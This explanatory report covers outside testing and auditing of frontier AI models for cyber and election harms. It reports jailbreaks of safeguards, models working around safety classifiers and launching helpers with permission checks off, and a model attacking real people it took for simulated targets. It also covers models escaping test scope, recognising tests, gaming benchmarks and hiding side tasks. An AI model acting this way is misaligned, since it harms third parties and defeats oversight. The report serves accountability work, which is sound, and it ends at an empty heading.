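# Third-party testing of frontier AI models for election and cyber harms, and how assurance laboratories could work

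## Who tests frontier AI models now, and for what

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that one system can write software, answer questions about medicine or voting, draft letters and, increasingly, act as an agent that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The group of frontier models changes fast. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) lists three launches on 22 September 2026 alone, Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI.

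A developer usually publishes a system card with a new model, describing the model, the company's tests and their results, and the protections built around it. The developer also has a safety framework, a standing policy for all its models. The framework names the dangers the company worries about and sets thresholds, which are levels of measured capability at which extra measures apply. For example, a framework might restrict who may use a model once its hacking ability reaches a certain level, and the system card would report how one model did on the hacking tests. A 2025 California law, SB 53, makes publishing a framework mandatory for the largest developers. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's implementation of the law to matter well beyond the state.

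The problem is that the same company sets the rules, runs and grades the tests, and sells the model. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts this with cars in the United States, which a federal agency crash-tests before publishing the data, to show how far AI companies still police themselves. A developer in a hurry can test too briefly or choose a test that misses the danger, even if it believes its own system card is accurate. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) favors outside assessment because it reduces conflicts of interest and brings in a wider range of expertise to look for problems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI outputs on faith in institutions when verifiable evidence could replace that faith.

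In November 2024 the US government's testing institute published its evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's best models. According to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025), the testers got past the model's safeguards with publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat such protections. The model is long out of date, and presumably so are those jailbreaks, but this early outside test found a weakness that customers would have wanted to know about.

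### First, second and third parties

People have argued for a long time over who may vouch for a product, and there is a settled vocabulary for it. It comes from two international bodies that write technical standards, ISO and IEC. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines its subject as the demonstration that "specified requirements" are fulfilled, and sorts the work by who does it:

- A first-party assessment comes from the person or organisation that provides the thing under assessment, or that is itself under assessment.
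- A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user interest in the thing, such as a buyer.
- A third-party assessment comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

A carmaker that crash-tests its own cars is doing first-party testing. A taxi company that tries out a car before ordering two hundred of them is doing second-party testing. Third-party testing is done by a laboratory that neither makes cars nor uses them commercially.

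Under the standard, an external body that acts on the provider's behalf and under its control counts as the provider. If a developer hires an outside security firm to attack its new model, tells the firm what to try and decides what it may say afterwards, the work is therefore still first-party testing. The standard also distinguishes independence from impartiality. Independence is freedom from another organisation's control or authority, while impartiality is objectivity about the outcome, which can be understood as freedom from bias or from conflicts of interest. A testing firm could be independent without being impartial if it takes no orders from the developer but hopes for another contract.

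Governments fit this scheme badly. ISO/IEC list regulators who protect consumers as an example of second parties, because they represent users. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) instead treats government as a fourth kind of assessor with its own role. Usage is looser in AI policy. The Center for Democracy and Technology applies "third-party assessment" to practices in which outside parties assess, evaluate, audit or verify a system. On that reading, a third-party tester is any body that is neither the model's maker nor its customer. A government institute that only tests models would qualify, but a defence ministry trying out a model before buying it would not, so offices of the same government can fall into different categories.

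Outside testing takes money and time, so nobody wants it for everything. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) lists high risks from non-compliance as one reason it may be needed. A model that can break into computer networks seems to be a reasonable candidate for such testing.

### Kinds of test

In conformity assessment, "testing" means only finding out one or more characteristics of a thing by following a set procedure. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a NIST primer (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), adds that a test does not include an attestation, the formal statement that the thing meets its requirements. A model's score on a hacking test is a measurement, and someone still has to decide what score would be too high.

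The cheapest test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks given to every model in the same form. *AISI Research*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a common version in which testers ask a model hundreds of questions to quickly gauge its abilities. Benchmarks make it easy to compare models, but the results are easily spoiled because questions leak into training data. A model that knows the theory of hacking also may not be able to carry out an attack.

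In red teaming, testers play attackers instead of working through a fixed list of questions. The result depends on how skilled they are and how long they have. A successful attack proves that the model has a weakness, but if the testers find none, a more skilled team or one with more time still might.

Benchmarks and red teaming are methods of testing, but tests also differ in purpose, and people often confuse capability tests with safeguard tests. A capability test measures what a model can do when it tries. Testers usually reduce the model's safeguards first, because a refusal to write an attack program doesn't show whether the model could write one. A safeguard test leaves the protections on and checks whether they stop harmful use of the model in the form the public gets.

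A model can do well on capability tests and badly on safeguard tests, so it matters which of them a report contains. A government institute's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet covered three areas of capability (biology, cyber, and software and AI development) and also tested safeguards. A month later the institute published its evaluation of OpenAI's o1, for which Brookings lists only the three capability areas. Someone who heard that "the government tested o1" might well have assumed that the testers had tried to jailbreak it.

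Some newer work examines what a model does unasked, rather than what it can do or what a misuser can get out of it. On 28 September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

An audit examines the company, much as a food inspector reads a kitchen's refrigerator log to check whether the kitchen keeps to its rules. An auditor of an AI developer would check, for example, whether the company ran the tests it promised in its framework, and whether it ran them before release. ISO/IEC note that the requirements have to be settled before the audit starts, because otherwise the auditor cannot know what information to collect. A company with an undemanding framework can therefore pass its audit easily.

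### The testers

Developers' own teams do most of the testing. They see the model first, know how it was built and can run it without safeguards whenever they like. Every outside tester has only some of this access and knowledge.

The main US government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests models by agreement with their developers. Its official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, which ABC News reports is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported in May 2026 that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

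That British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside the government's science and technology department. It has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how precarious its access can be. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked American developers to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and UK AISI regained early access only after 17 days.

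The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. The Act lets the Commission demand information from developers, evaluate models itself and impose fines.

METR, a private American non-profit, is best known for measuring how long a task an AI agent can complete by itself, based on the time the task would take a human. Apollo Research, a private British firm, specialises in checking whether models deceive the people who use or test them. Private and public testers are connected. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count Apollo among the organisations that grew up around UK AISI, and several national institutes and independent evaluators now use UK AISI's free testing software, Inspect.

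### From promises to agreements

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the Biden White House that they would test their models before release, partly with the help of independent experts. That November the United States and Britain both set up AI safety institutes. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release, and it published its first evaluations within months. Britain renamed its institute early in 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security", and in June the US Commerce Secretary turned the American one into CAISI, which Carvao (2025) read as a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation. Testing continued under the new names and in some respects grew. By May 2026 CAISI had agreements with five developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind,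 Microsoft and xAI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The same year brought Executive Order 14409, which deals with models that have strong cyber capabilities, and the first laws on outside audits of frontier developers. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the White House had not released the text.

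### Why cyberattacks and elections

Government testing so far focuses almost entirely on cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's description of its own role, names those three as the "demonstrable risks" it will concentrate on and does not mention elections. The closest item is "malign foreign influence", but that concerns adversaries' AI systems, so it would not cover an American model that gave American voters the wrong registration deadline. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has come somewhat closer to testing for election harms. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists "human influence" alongside cyber security among the areas AISI tested in its first two years, and AISI has published large experiments in *Science* on how conversational AI persuades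 people. But persuasion is only one part of the risk to elections, and these experiments study what makes AI persuasive in general; they are not routine checks of each new model before a vote.

Cyber testing understandably came first, since the threat is immediate and comparatively easy to test. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said there was evidence that AI had assisted an attack on the country's work and pensions ministry the week before, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A tester can build a practice network and see whether a model can break into it. Election harm is harder to test because it may come from many short, undramatic conversations whose effect, if any, is on what voters believe or whether they vote. Some answers are plainly wrong, such as a false polling date.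 For others, people of different parties will disagree about what is fair, and a government that grades models' answers about an election is usually competing in that election.

That makes the two harms useful to study together. Cyber testing shows how far outside testers can get with money, secrecy and a clear measure of success. Election testing lacks at least the clear measure, and the most obvious tester has a stake in the result. Good testing for cyber harms does not by itself carry over to election harms. Carnahan and Phelps illustrate this kind of mistake with a coffee pot, which a standard cannot show to be electrically safe if it covers the cord but not the heating element.

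## What it takes to verify a developer's claim

People in AI policy tend to use "verification" for all the ways an outsider can check a system card. ISO and IEC use the word more narrowly. Their general vocabulary, ISO/IEC 17000, defines verification as confirming with objective evidence that a claim is true, and validation as confirming with objective evidence that a claim is plausible for a specific intended use. Under ISO/IEC 17029, their standard for the bodies that do this work, verification applies to past events and results already obtained, while validation applies to a future use.

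Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot gave the correct voter registration deadline in 98% of 1,000 test questions. A verifier would obtain the questions, run them again and check the answers, and might well confirm the claim. A county election office that wants to put the chatbot on its website would still need to know whether the test questions resemble what its own voters ask, and whether one wrong answer in fifty is tolerable in the week before the deadline. These are questions of validation, and rerunning the test can't answer them.

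Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a test of how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an influence campaign by itself. The score fell within the range that the company associates with the second tier of its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to measure further progress and the people to be influenced were simulated. A verifier could confirm the score, but how much it indicates about the manipulation of real voters is a validation question, which Anthropic in effect left open.

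*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them, so an evaluation, unlike verification, doesn't have to start from a claim. The paper proposes audits in which auditors would both verify a frontier developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against standards, which would involve more than reading records.

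Certification is a third party's attestation that something meets specified requirements. Accreditation is a similar attestation that a certifier or laboratory is competent. People who never read the test report rely on the certificate, often long after the test. A certifier therefore needs a written requirement and some reason to think that the product will continue to meet it, and both are scarce for frontier models.

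### Four kinds of claim

The evidence needed to settle a claim depends on what the claim is about. Most safety claims in system cards concern a model's capabilities, its safeguards, the company's process, or what has happened since release.

"The model is below our cyber threshold" is a capability claim. To check it, testers need the model with its safeguards off, a serious effort to draw out what it can do, and a threshold precise enough to tell whether a result crosses it. The threshold is often too vague for this. Anthropic's framework has two cyber tiers. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known attack techniques but still depends on people for large operations. A Tier 2 model conducts whole operations autonomously and develops novel offensive capabilities. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 but says it is getting closer to Tier 2. It also reports that the model built complete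 exploits in 222 of 410 runs on a test using flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Neither definition contains a score, so somebody has to judge what 222 out of 410 means for the tier. Mowshowitz (2026) raises a similar problem about biology in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the next system card. He agrees that the model has not reached the second biology threshold, but asks what higher number would have triggered it.

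"The model blocks harmful requests" is a safeguard claim with two parts. Coverage means that the safeguards react to undisguised harmful requests, and robustness means that they hold against someone trying to get round them. Testers can settle coverage with a large sample of requests, but they need skilled attackers to test robustness. For both, they need the product as the public gets it, and they should also send harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise pass.

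To verify a process claim such as "we followed our framework", an auditor has to read records showing when the tests took place, what the release checklist required, who approved the release and whether anyone objected. Interviews and repeating a sample of the company's own tests also help, but prompting the model can't settle the claim. Outside testing of the model is easily mistaken for this kind of check. METR tested Mythos 5.1 before release for its ability to automate AI research, and Anthropic published the findings beside its own conclusion that the model had not crossed the relevant threshold. But METR stated in a footnote that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies, so the threshold claim is still first-party.

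An outcome claim, such as "we have seen no serious misuse", is only as reliable as the company's monitoring. If the monitoring catches one serious incident in ten and twenty have occurred, there is still about a 12% chance that it has caught none of them (0.9²⁰). An auditor would want to know the catch rate, which the company can estimate by planting known examples of misuse in the traffic and counting how many the monitors find. Reports from victims and police would help identify cases the monitors miss. The company may not keep its logs for long, though. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for its current top public model, gives 30 days as the default period for keeping data for safety monitoring. An auditor who arrives after three months may find little beyond what the monitors had already flagged, and so may be unable to check what they missed.

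### One sentence from a system card

In its summary of the cyber work on Fable 5.1, Anthropic writes, "We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1." This is probably true, but checking it requires working out what it means.

A verifier first needs to know which model version the claim covers. Anthropic published the card on 1 September 2026 and tested the final snapshots of the models, except where the card notes otherwise. Fable 5.2 followed ten weeks later, so the sentence gives no direct evidence about it.

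The product being tested also includes safeguards. A probe monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything that looks cyber-related to a separate AI classifier. The system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, blocked requests go to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic can change any of this without changing the model's name. It launched Fable 5 in June 2026, brought it back with a new cyber classifier by 1 July, and later adjusted the biology safeguards to block fewer harmless requests. "Fable 5" has therefore referred to at least three different products, and a jailbreak test from June applies only to the first.

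The claim covers a narrower threat than it may seem to. It applies only to jailbreaks graded "critical severity", so jailbreaks of lower grades could still exist. Fable 5.1 also lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code. A criminal who uses it to find them in somebody else's open-source program has not jailbroken anything, so the claim does not cover that harm.

Verifying a claim that testers found no flaw requires knowing how hard they tried, because the same result could follow an afternoon's work or a year's work by a national intelligence agency. Fable 5 shows how much this matters. SecurityWeek reported that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for finding flaws, without producing a universal jailbreak, which is a single method that unlocks a broad range of forbidden requests. Within about three weeks of release, however,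 somebody had a jailbreak serious enough to prompt US export controls, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The bug bounty result may still have been correct, since a jailbreak can do damage without being universal.

Taken literally, the sentence could be refuted by almost no outside test. If a student broke Fable 5.1's safeguards the next day, it would remain true that Anthropic had found nothing by 1 September. Only information from inside the company, such as a finding that a tester reported but the card left out, could show the sentence to be false. It is a process claim, about a search and its results, although most readers will take it for a safeguard claim. Outsiders could test a version such as: "Ten experienced attackers with the public product and $50,000 of usage failed to get a working attack program in four weeks."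 A second team could try the same thing and succeed.

### One model, two products

Anthropic's current pair of models makes the problem of versions and safeguards worse. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

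On Anthropic's product page for Fable 5.2, the "Fable 5.2" column of the results table includes two cybersecurity scores labelled "Mythos 5.2", 76.3% on CyScenarioBench and 89.6% on CVE Rediscovery. A reader who misses the label could take these as scores for Fable, the model anyone can subscribe to. In most Claude applications, cyber requests that Fable's safeguards flag go to Opus 4.8, so a cybersecurity test of Fable there would largely measure the older model.

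On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, the same page reports similar scores for both products, 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos, presumably because these tasks seldom trigger the safeguards. A result for one product can therefore apply to the other if the test avoids the areas the safeguards cover.

Anthropic made this inference explicitly for the previous pair. Its classifiers had fired consistently on all the cyber capability tests, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, and Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gave no additional help with cyber tasks. It reported no separate cyber scores for Fable. The conclusion is fair for undisguised requests like those in the tests, but attackers will make their requests look innocent. When a disguised request gets past the classifiers, the attacker is using the full model, so Mythos's scores are the relevant ones. The conclusion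 about Fable's capability therefore depends on the classifiers being hard to fool, which is a claim about safeguards.

The opposite mistake is just as possible. If Mythos answers a dangerous biology question, that doesn't show that Fable would, because Fable's safeguards might intervene. Some properties should carry over because they belong to the underlying model they share. Anthropic used this reasoning when it launched the first pair in June, arguing that Fable 5 would be about as well aligned as Mythos 5. That seems plausible for the answers that Fable itself writes.

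Even the name "Mythos" is not precise enough for a test report, so a tester also has to record the settings. In one part of the September card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having more permissive safeguards than Fable, and in another as having none. For the cyber tests, it switched the safeguards off. There is also a "helpful-only" version, trained without safeguards.

### How much a clean run of tests can show

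Suppose the version and settings are clear, and the model refuses all 300 harmful requests a tester sends. How often might it still fail?

Call the true failure rate *p*. If the trials are independent, the chance that one of them passes is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening, so it solves

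(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), or about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 clean trials, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. A model that fails once in every hundred requests would have about a 5% chance of passing this test. If people sent it a million such requests, it would answer about 10,000 of them.

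By the same rule, a tester needs about 30,000 trials (exactly 29,956) to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that occurs once in 10,000 trials. With 10,000 trials the chance is 63%, and with 300 it is 3%. Anthropic found failures this rare during its internal use of Mythos 5.1. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very occasionally launched helper agents with permission checks disabled. A test of a few hundred tasks would almost certainly have missed this behavior.

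The number of trials can mislead if they aren't independent. Three hundred rewordings of one question are closer to one independent trial than to 300. Anthropic's 410 runs on the browser test came from 41 vulnerabilities, each tested five times in each of two modes. A tester learns much less from five runs on one vulnerability than from one run on each of five different ones.

A bigger problem is that the rule applies to requests drawn at random from the same pool as the test requests, and attackers don't choose theirs at random. They try a request, watch how the model responds, and change the wording, looking for a phrasing that works. The tester has estimated an average over the pool, which can be close to zero even if one phrasing works every time. If the pool doesn't contain that phrasing, a million clean trials won't reveal it. Once someone posts it on a web forum, the model's failure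 rate with people who want to do harm could rise from nearly zero to nearly 100% within a day.

If a safeguard fails 1% of the time, an attacker who can make 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Poireault reported that Fable 5's new classifier blocked the jailbreak behind the export controls "in over 99% of cases". That percentage alone doesn't show whether the remaining cases are random or share some feature. If they are random, an attacker can keep trying, at least until the company notices and closes the account. If they share a feature, an attacker who identifies it may get through nearly every time.

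A large random sample and the 3/*n* rule are the right tools for measuring coverage. For robustness, a tester does better to report the number of people who tried to get through, their skill and access, and how long they worked before they first succeeded or gave up.

Test conditions can also differ from real ones in ways that a larger sample cannot correct. In July 2026, during a cyber evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. In its reasoning, the model frequently treated its targets as simulated parts of the test, on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results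 in other developers' models. They advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour in a simulation on the grounds that the model had realised it was in one. The July incident strongly supports this advice, because the people targeted were real.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors can reach the same favourable conclusion after very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an auditor examined and how much they took on trust.

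| Level | Typical length | What the auditors get | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Query access to several versions of one system, with control over its safety classifiers; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Abilities that take sophisticated effort to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
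| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Some access to the internals of key systems; samples of training and testing logs; decision records; interviews across departments | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties |
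| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; checks on the computer hardware; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Entirely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in long-trusted cryptography |

The lower two levels can catch mistakes and sloppiness, and the upper two are meant to catch lies as well. At AAL-1 the auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. They would typically conclude that they found no evidence in three weeks of testing that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields would not call this an audit. At AAL-2 the auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's internal tests, which can expose cherry-picked results, and check that the model they are testing is the one the public uses. An auditor at this level could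 settle a process claim, such as whether the company followed its own release rules for a particular model.

AAL-3 auditors see major decisions as they happen and account for the company's computing power, so they should be able to detect a large undisclosed training run. Someone who expects the company to exploit every opening would need AAL-4, which borrows from arms control. Brundage and colleagues suggest it could be used, for example, to check a safety agreement between the United States and China.

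They recommend AAL-1 now as the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the upper levels several million dollars a year, though they call these figures very uncertain. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would become achievable by the middle of the year. With heavy investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

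METR's work on Mythos 5.1 suggests that practice in the summer of 2026 was still near the bottom of this scale. METR had access for ten business days, could see the model's reasoning, and ran three tasks of its own. Its primary evidence was background knowledge of earlier models, together with material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. The work was useful, and METR formed its own view, but the review resembles AAL-1 much more than AAL-2.

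Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessments as of December 2025 and found that most testers had only the access of an ordinary user. System cards often left out how the outside testers had worked, and sometimes who they were. Contracts were confidential and different each time. Each test covered a system at one point in time, and companies often updated the system without having it retested. Few assessors examined safeguards, platform-wide controls or a company's safety culture. Participation was voluntary, and testers depended on developers for access and sometimes for money. Several of the authors work for organizations that could get more auditing work under the proposal, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they have some interest in finding gaps. However, readers of system cards can see most of these gaps for themselves.

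They also warn that an audit can be accurate about what it examined and still give a misleading picture of the company. The auditors may have tested the safest model while a riskier one runs internally. Settings may change after the test, as they did with Fable 5. Parts that are harmless separately may be dangerous together, for example when a user splits a prohibited task between two conversations that each look harmless. Or a company may protect its public product well but secure its model files poorly. This would be a particular problem for Fable 5.1, which has the same weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) as Mythos 5.1. A thief who copied them could run the model without Fable's classifiers, which would make every safeguard test irrelevant.

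### Is it too early to certify safety?

In 2024, the British AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described the science as "too nascent" for outside evaluations to serve as certification, meaning confident assurance that a system is safe. The institute did expect such evaluations to provide independent verification of companies' claims. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to verify claims, and to state how sure they are.

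The institute's main difficulty was elicitation, the work of drawing out everything a model can do. Testers improve the prompts, give the model tools, train it further on similar tasks and break its safeguards, but they still don't know how close they have come to what a well-motivated attacker could achieve. The institute said it had a long way to go before it could claim to be close. The AALs offer only limited help with this, because they mostly measure how much of the company auditors can see and how far they have to trust it. Even if an AAL-4 auditor were certain that a developer had run every test honestly, the tests could still have missed some of what the model can do.

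Some things have improved since 2024. The institute eventually wanted to define in advance which results would put a model over a threshold. Developers now at least write thresholds down, although Anthropic's cyber tiers and Mowshowitz's complaint show how much judgement remains. Developers have also begun to set out their safety arguments in a form that outsiders can challenge. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case on misalignment into eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims, so an auditor can check separately what each one depends on.

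The claims are still worded in a way that makes them hard to refute. Claim 1 is that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". A month later, Mythos 5.1 scored 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as an earlier model, Mythos Preview, on a test of completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic had meanwhile strengthened its monitoring, and judged that the claim was not significantly weaker. That may be right, but nobody outside the company can tell what score would have changed that judgment. Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", is even harder to verify because sufficiency depends on what the model will encounter in the future, so in ISO's terms the claim calls for validation.

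Meanwhile, the models have become harder to test. They have more capabilities for testers to draw out, and the July incident shows that a model's behavior in a test can depend on whether it classifies the situation as a test. The case for verifying specific, dated claims about a named configuration is much stronger than it was in 2024, but the case for a general certificate of safety seems hardly stronger.

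The institute's access to models is also less settled than it might have hoped in 2024. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing for the first time. The report came in the same month as the White House's reported request to keep new models from the institute. Mowshowitz's November review of the Mythos 5.2 card again has a section on the institute's testing.

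## The access a tester needs, and proof that the tested model is the released one

A tester's access limits which claims it can settle. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) sort access into three levels. With black-box access, the tester sends requests and sees the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, and white-box access gives the tester everything, including the weights and the training data. The paper grew out of workshops that the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, held in late 2025 with Google's support. It covers only private testers, not governments.

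Access for checking developers' claims also differs by whether the safeguards are on and whether the tester can examine the company as well as the model. The four kinds of access are the public interface, an interface with reduced safeguards, the model's internal signals and weights, and the company's documents, logs and staff.

### Four levels of access

A tester using the public interface gets the same product as customers. This access suits tests of safeguard claims and simple factual checks, such as whether a chatbot gives the correct registration deadline. A tester can't use it to settle a capability claim or learn anything about the company's process. Granting it exposes little, since anyone with an account already has it. Hurel and colleagues still rate the risk of jailbreaks at this level as high, and the risk of distillation, in which someone trains a copy on the model's answers,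 as medium.

To establish what a model can do, testers need access to a version with reduced safeguards. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave cybersecurity and biology testers models both with and without protections, according to the company's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). A high score on a model with reduced safeguards shows that it has the ability, provided it didn't cheat. A low score is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because better tools or a larger budget might have raised the score. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites tests on the UK AI Security Institute's practice networks, where raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget.

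The main danger here is misuse or an accident, because the tester now holds a version that will carry out attacks. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described incidents at two outside testers. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access during a test, and found 19 events in which models went beyond the test's scope, two of which involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. At Irregular, a private security firm, a configuration mistake connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet. The test's fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain, and the model broke into the real website.

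Internal signals help a tester judge whether a score reflects real ability. They include the model's written reasoning, the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token, and the activity inside the network. When Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform, it found little sign of this in the answers. But in 52% of the samples, it found signs that the model recognised the test. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary use than the answers alone suggest.

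A tester who has the weights can also retrain the model to find out what a thief could do with it, but few outsiders have the computing power for that. When OpenAI wanted to know whether criminals could retrain its open-weight model gpt-oss for biological or cyber attacks, it did the retraining itself and asked outsiders to review the methods. The weights are also what a thief would most want. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of theft as high when someone is allowed to read the weights. They consider permission to change the weights riskier still, because an intruder could use it to plant a hidden fault.

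Testers need the company's documents, logs and staff to check process and outcome claims, which can't be settled even with access to the weights. These sources can't show by themselves what a model is able to do. According to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, documents show how a system was meant to work rather than how it runs, and a review of them holds for only one point in time. Leaks of this material would also do harm, because internal test results list weaknesses that the company may not have fixed, and training records would help a competitor rebuild the model.

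### Where developers' and testers' interests part

The RUSI, Forum and OpenAI papers all recommend matching access to the question and tightening security as access deepens. OpenAI's playbook is the most useful of the three on reporting. It says testers should state which claim they tested, how they checked for distorted scores, and exactly which system they used, including the reasoning setting, tools, safeguards, budget and "harness", the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of a long task. METR's first measurement suggested that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the test, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

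The disagreement is mostly about who decides how much access is enough. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models commits its signatories to giving outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but nobody has settled what is sufficient, and Hurel and colleagues decline to define it. The Frontier Model Forum would provide "only the minimum information necessary". It says that a version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful" for open-ended testing, which is an understatement, because many capability claims can't be checked without one. Developers have good reason for caution, since nobody can undo a leak of the weights, but caution can also spare them unwelcome findings.

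Publication causes a sharper conflict. Contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 require testers to get written approval before publishing, and treat anything they learn from an unreleased model as confidential. One excerpt exempts non-commercial research on publicly available versions. Testers with the earliest and deepest access are therefore the least free to disclose what they find. OpenAI says that it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and that no payment depends on the results. Even so, a laboratory that accepted these terms might find a serious danger before release and need the developer's permission to disclose it.

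Security controls can also give the developer the tester's private questions, which it could use to train its next model. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging testers' sessions and reviewing the pattern of their queries to help detect theft, but the logs would contain those questions. OpenAI offers some testers an arrangement under which it keeps no data, which protects the questions but makes theft harder to detect.

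### One name, several versions

Even with generous access and good tests, the result describes only the system the tester had. The developer may later train the model further, give it new tools, or edit its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. The developer may also serve a cheaper version under the same name, often made by quantisation, which rounds the model's weights to fewer digits.

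A new system prompt can matter as much as new training. Three times in 2025, users of the social network X got a version of xAI's chatbot, Grok, with a modified system prompt. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that two of these incidents were attributed to rogue employees and one to a bad update. A tester who checked Grok's answers about an election the day before one of these changes would have tested a different product from the one users then got.

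The clearest evidence of outright substitution comes from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports checks on 24 of their endpoints (addresses through which software reaches a model). Eleven failed an identity test, and another three differed substantially from the official model. This is weak evidence about frontier developers, who have more to lose if caught, but their customers can't see which model is answering either.

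### Hashes and statistical tests

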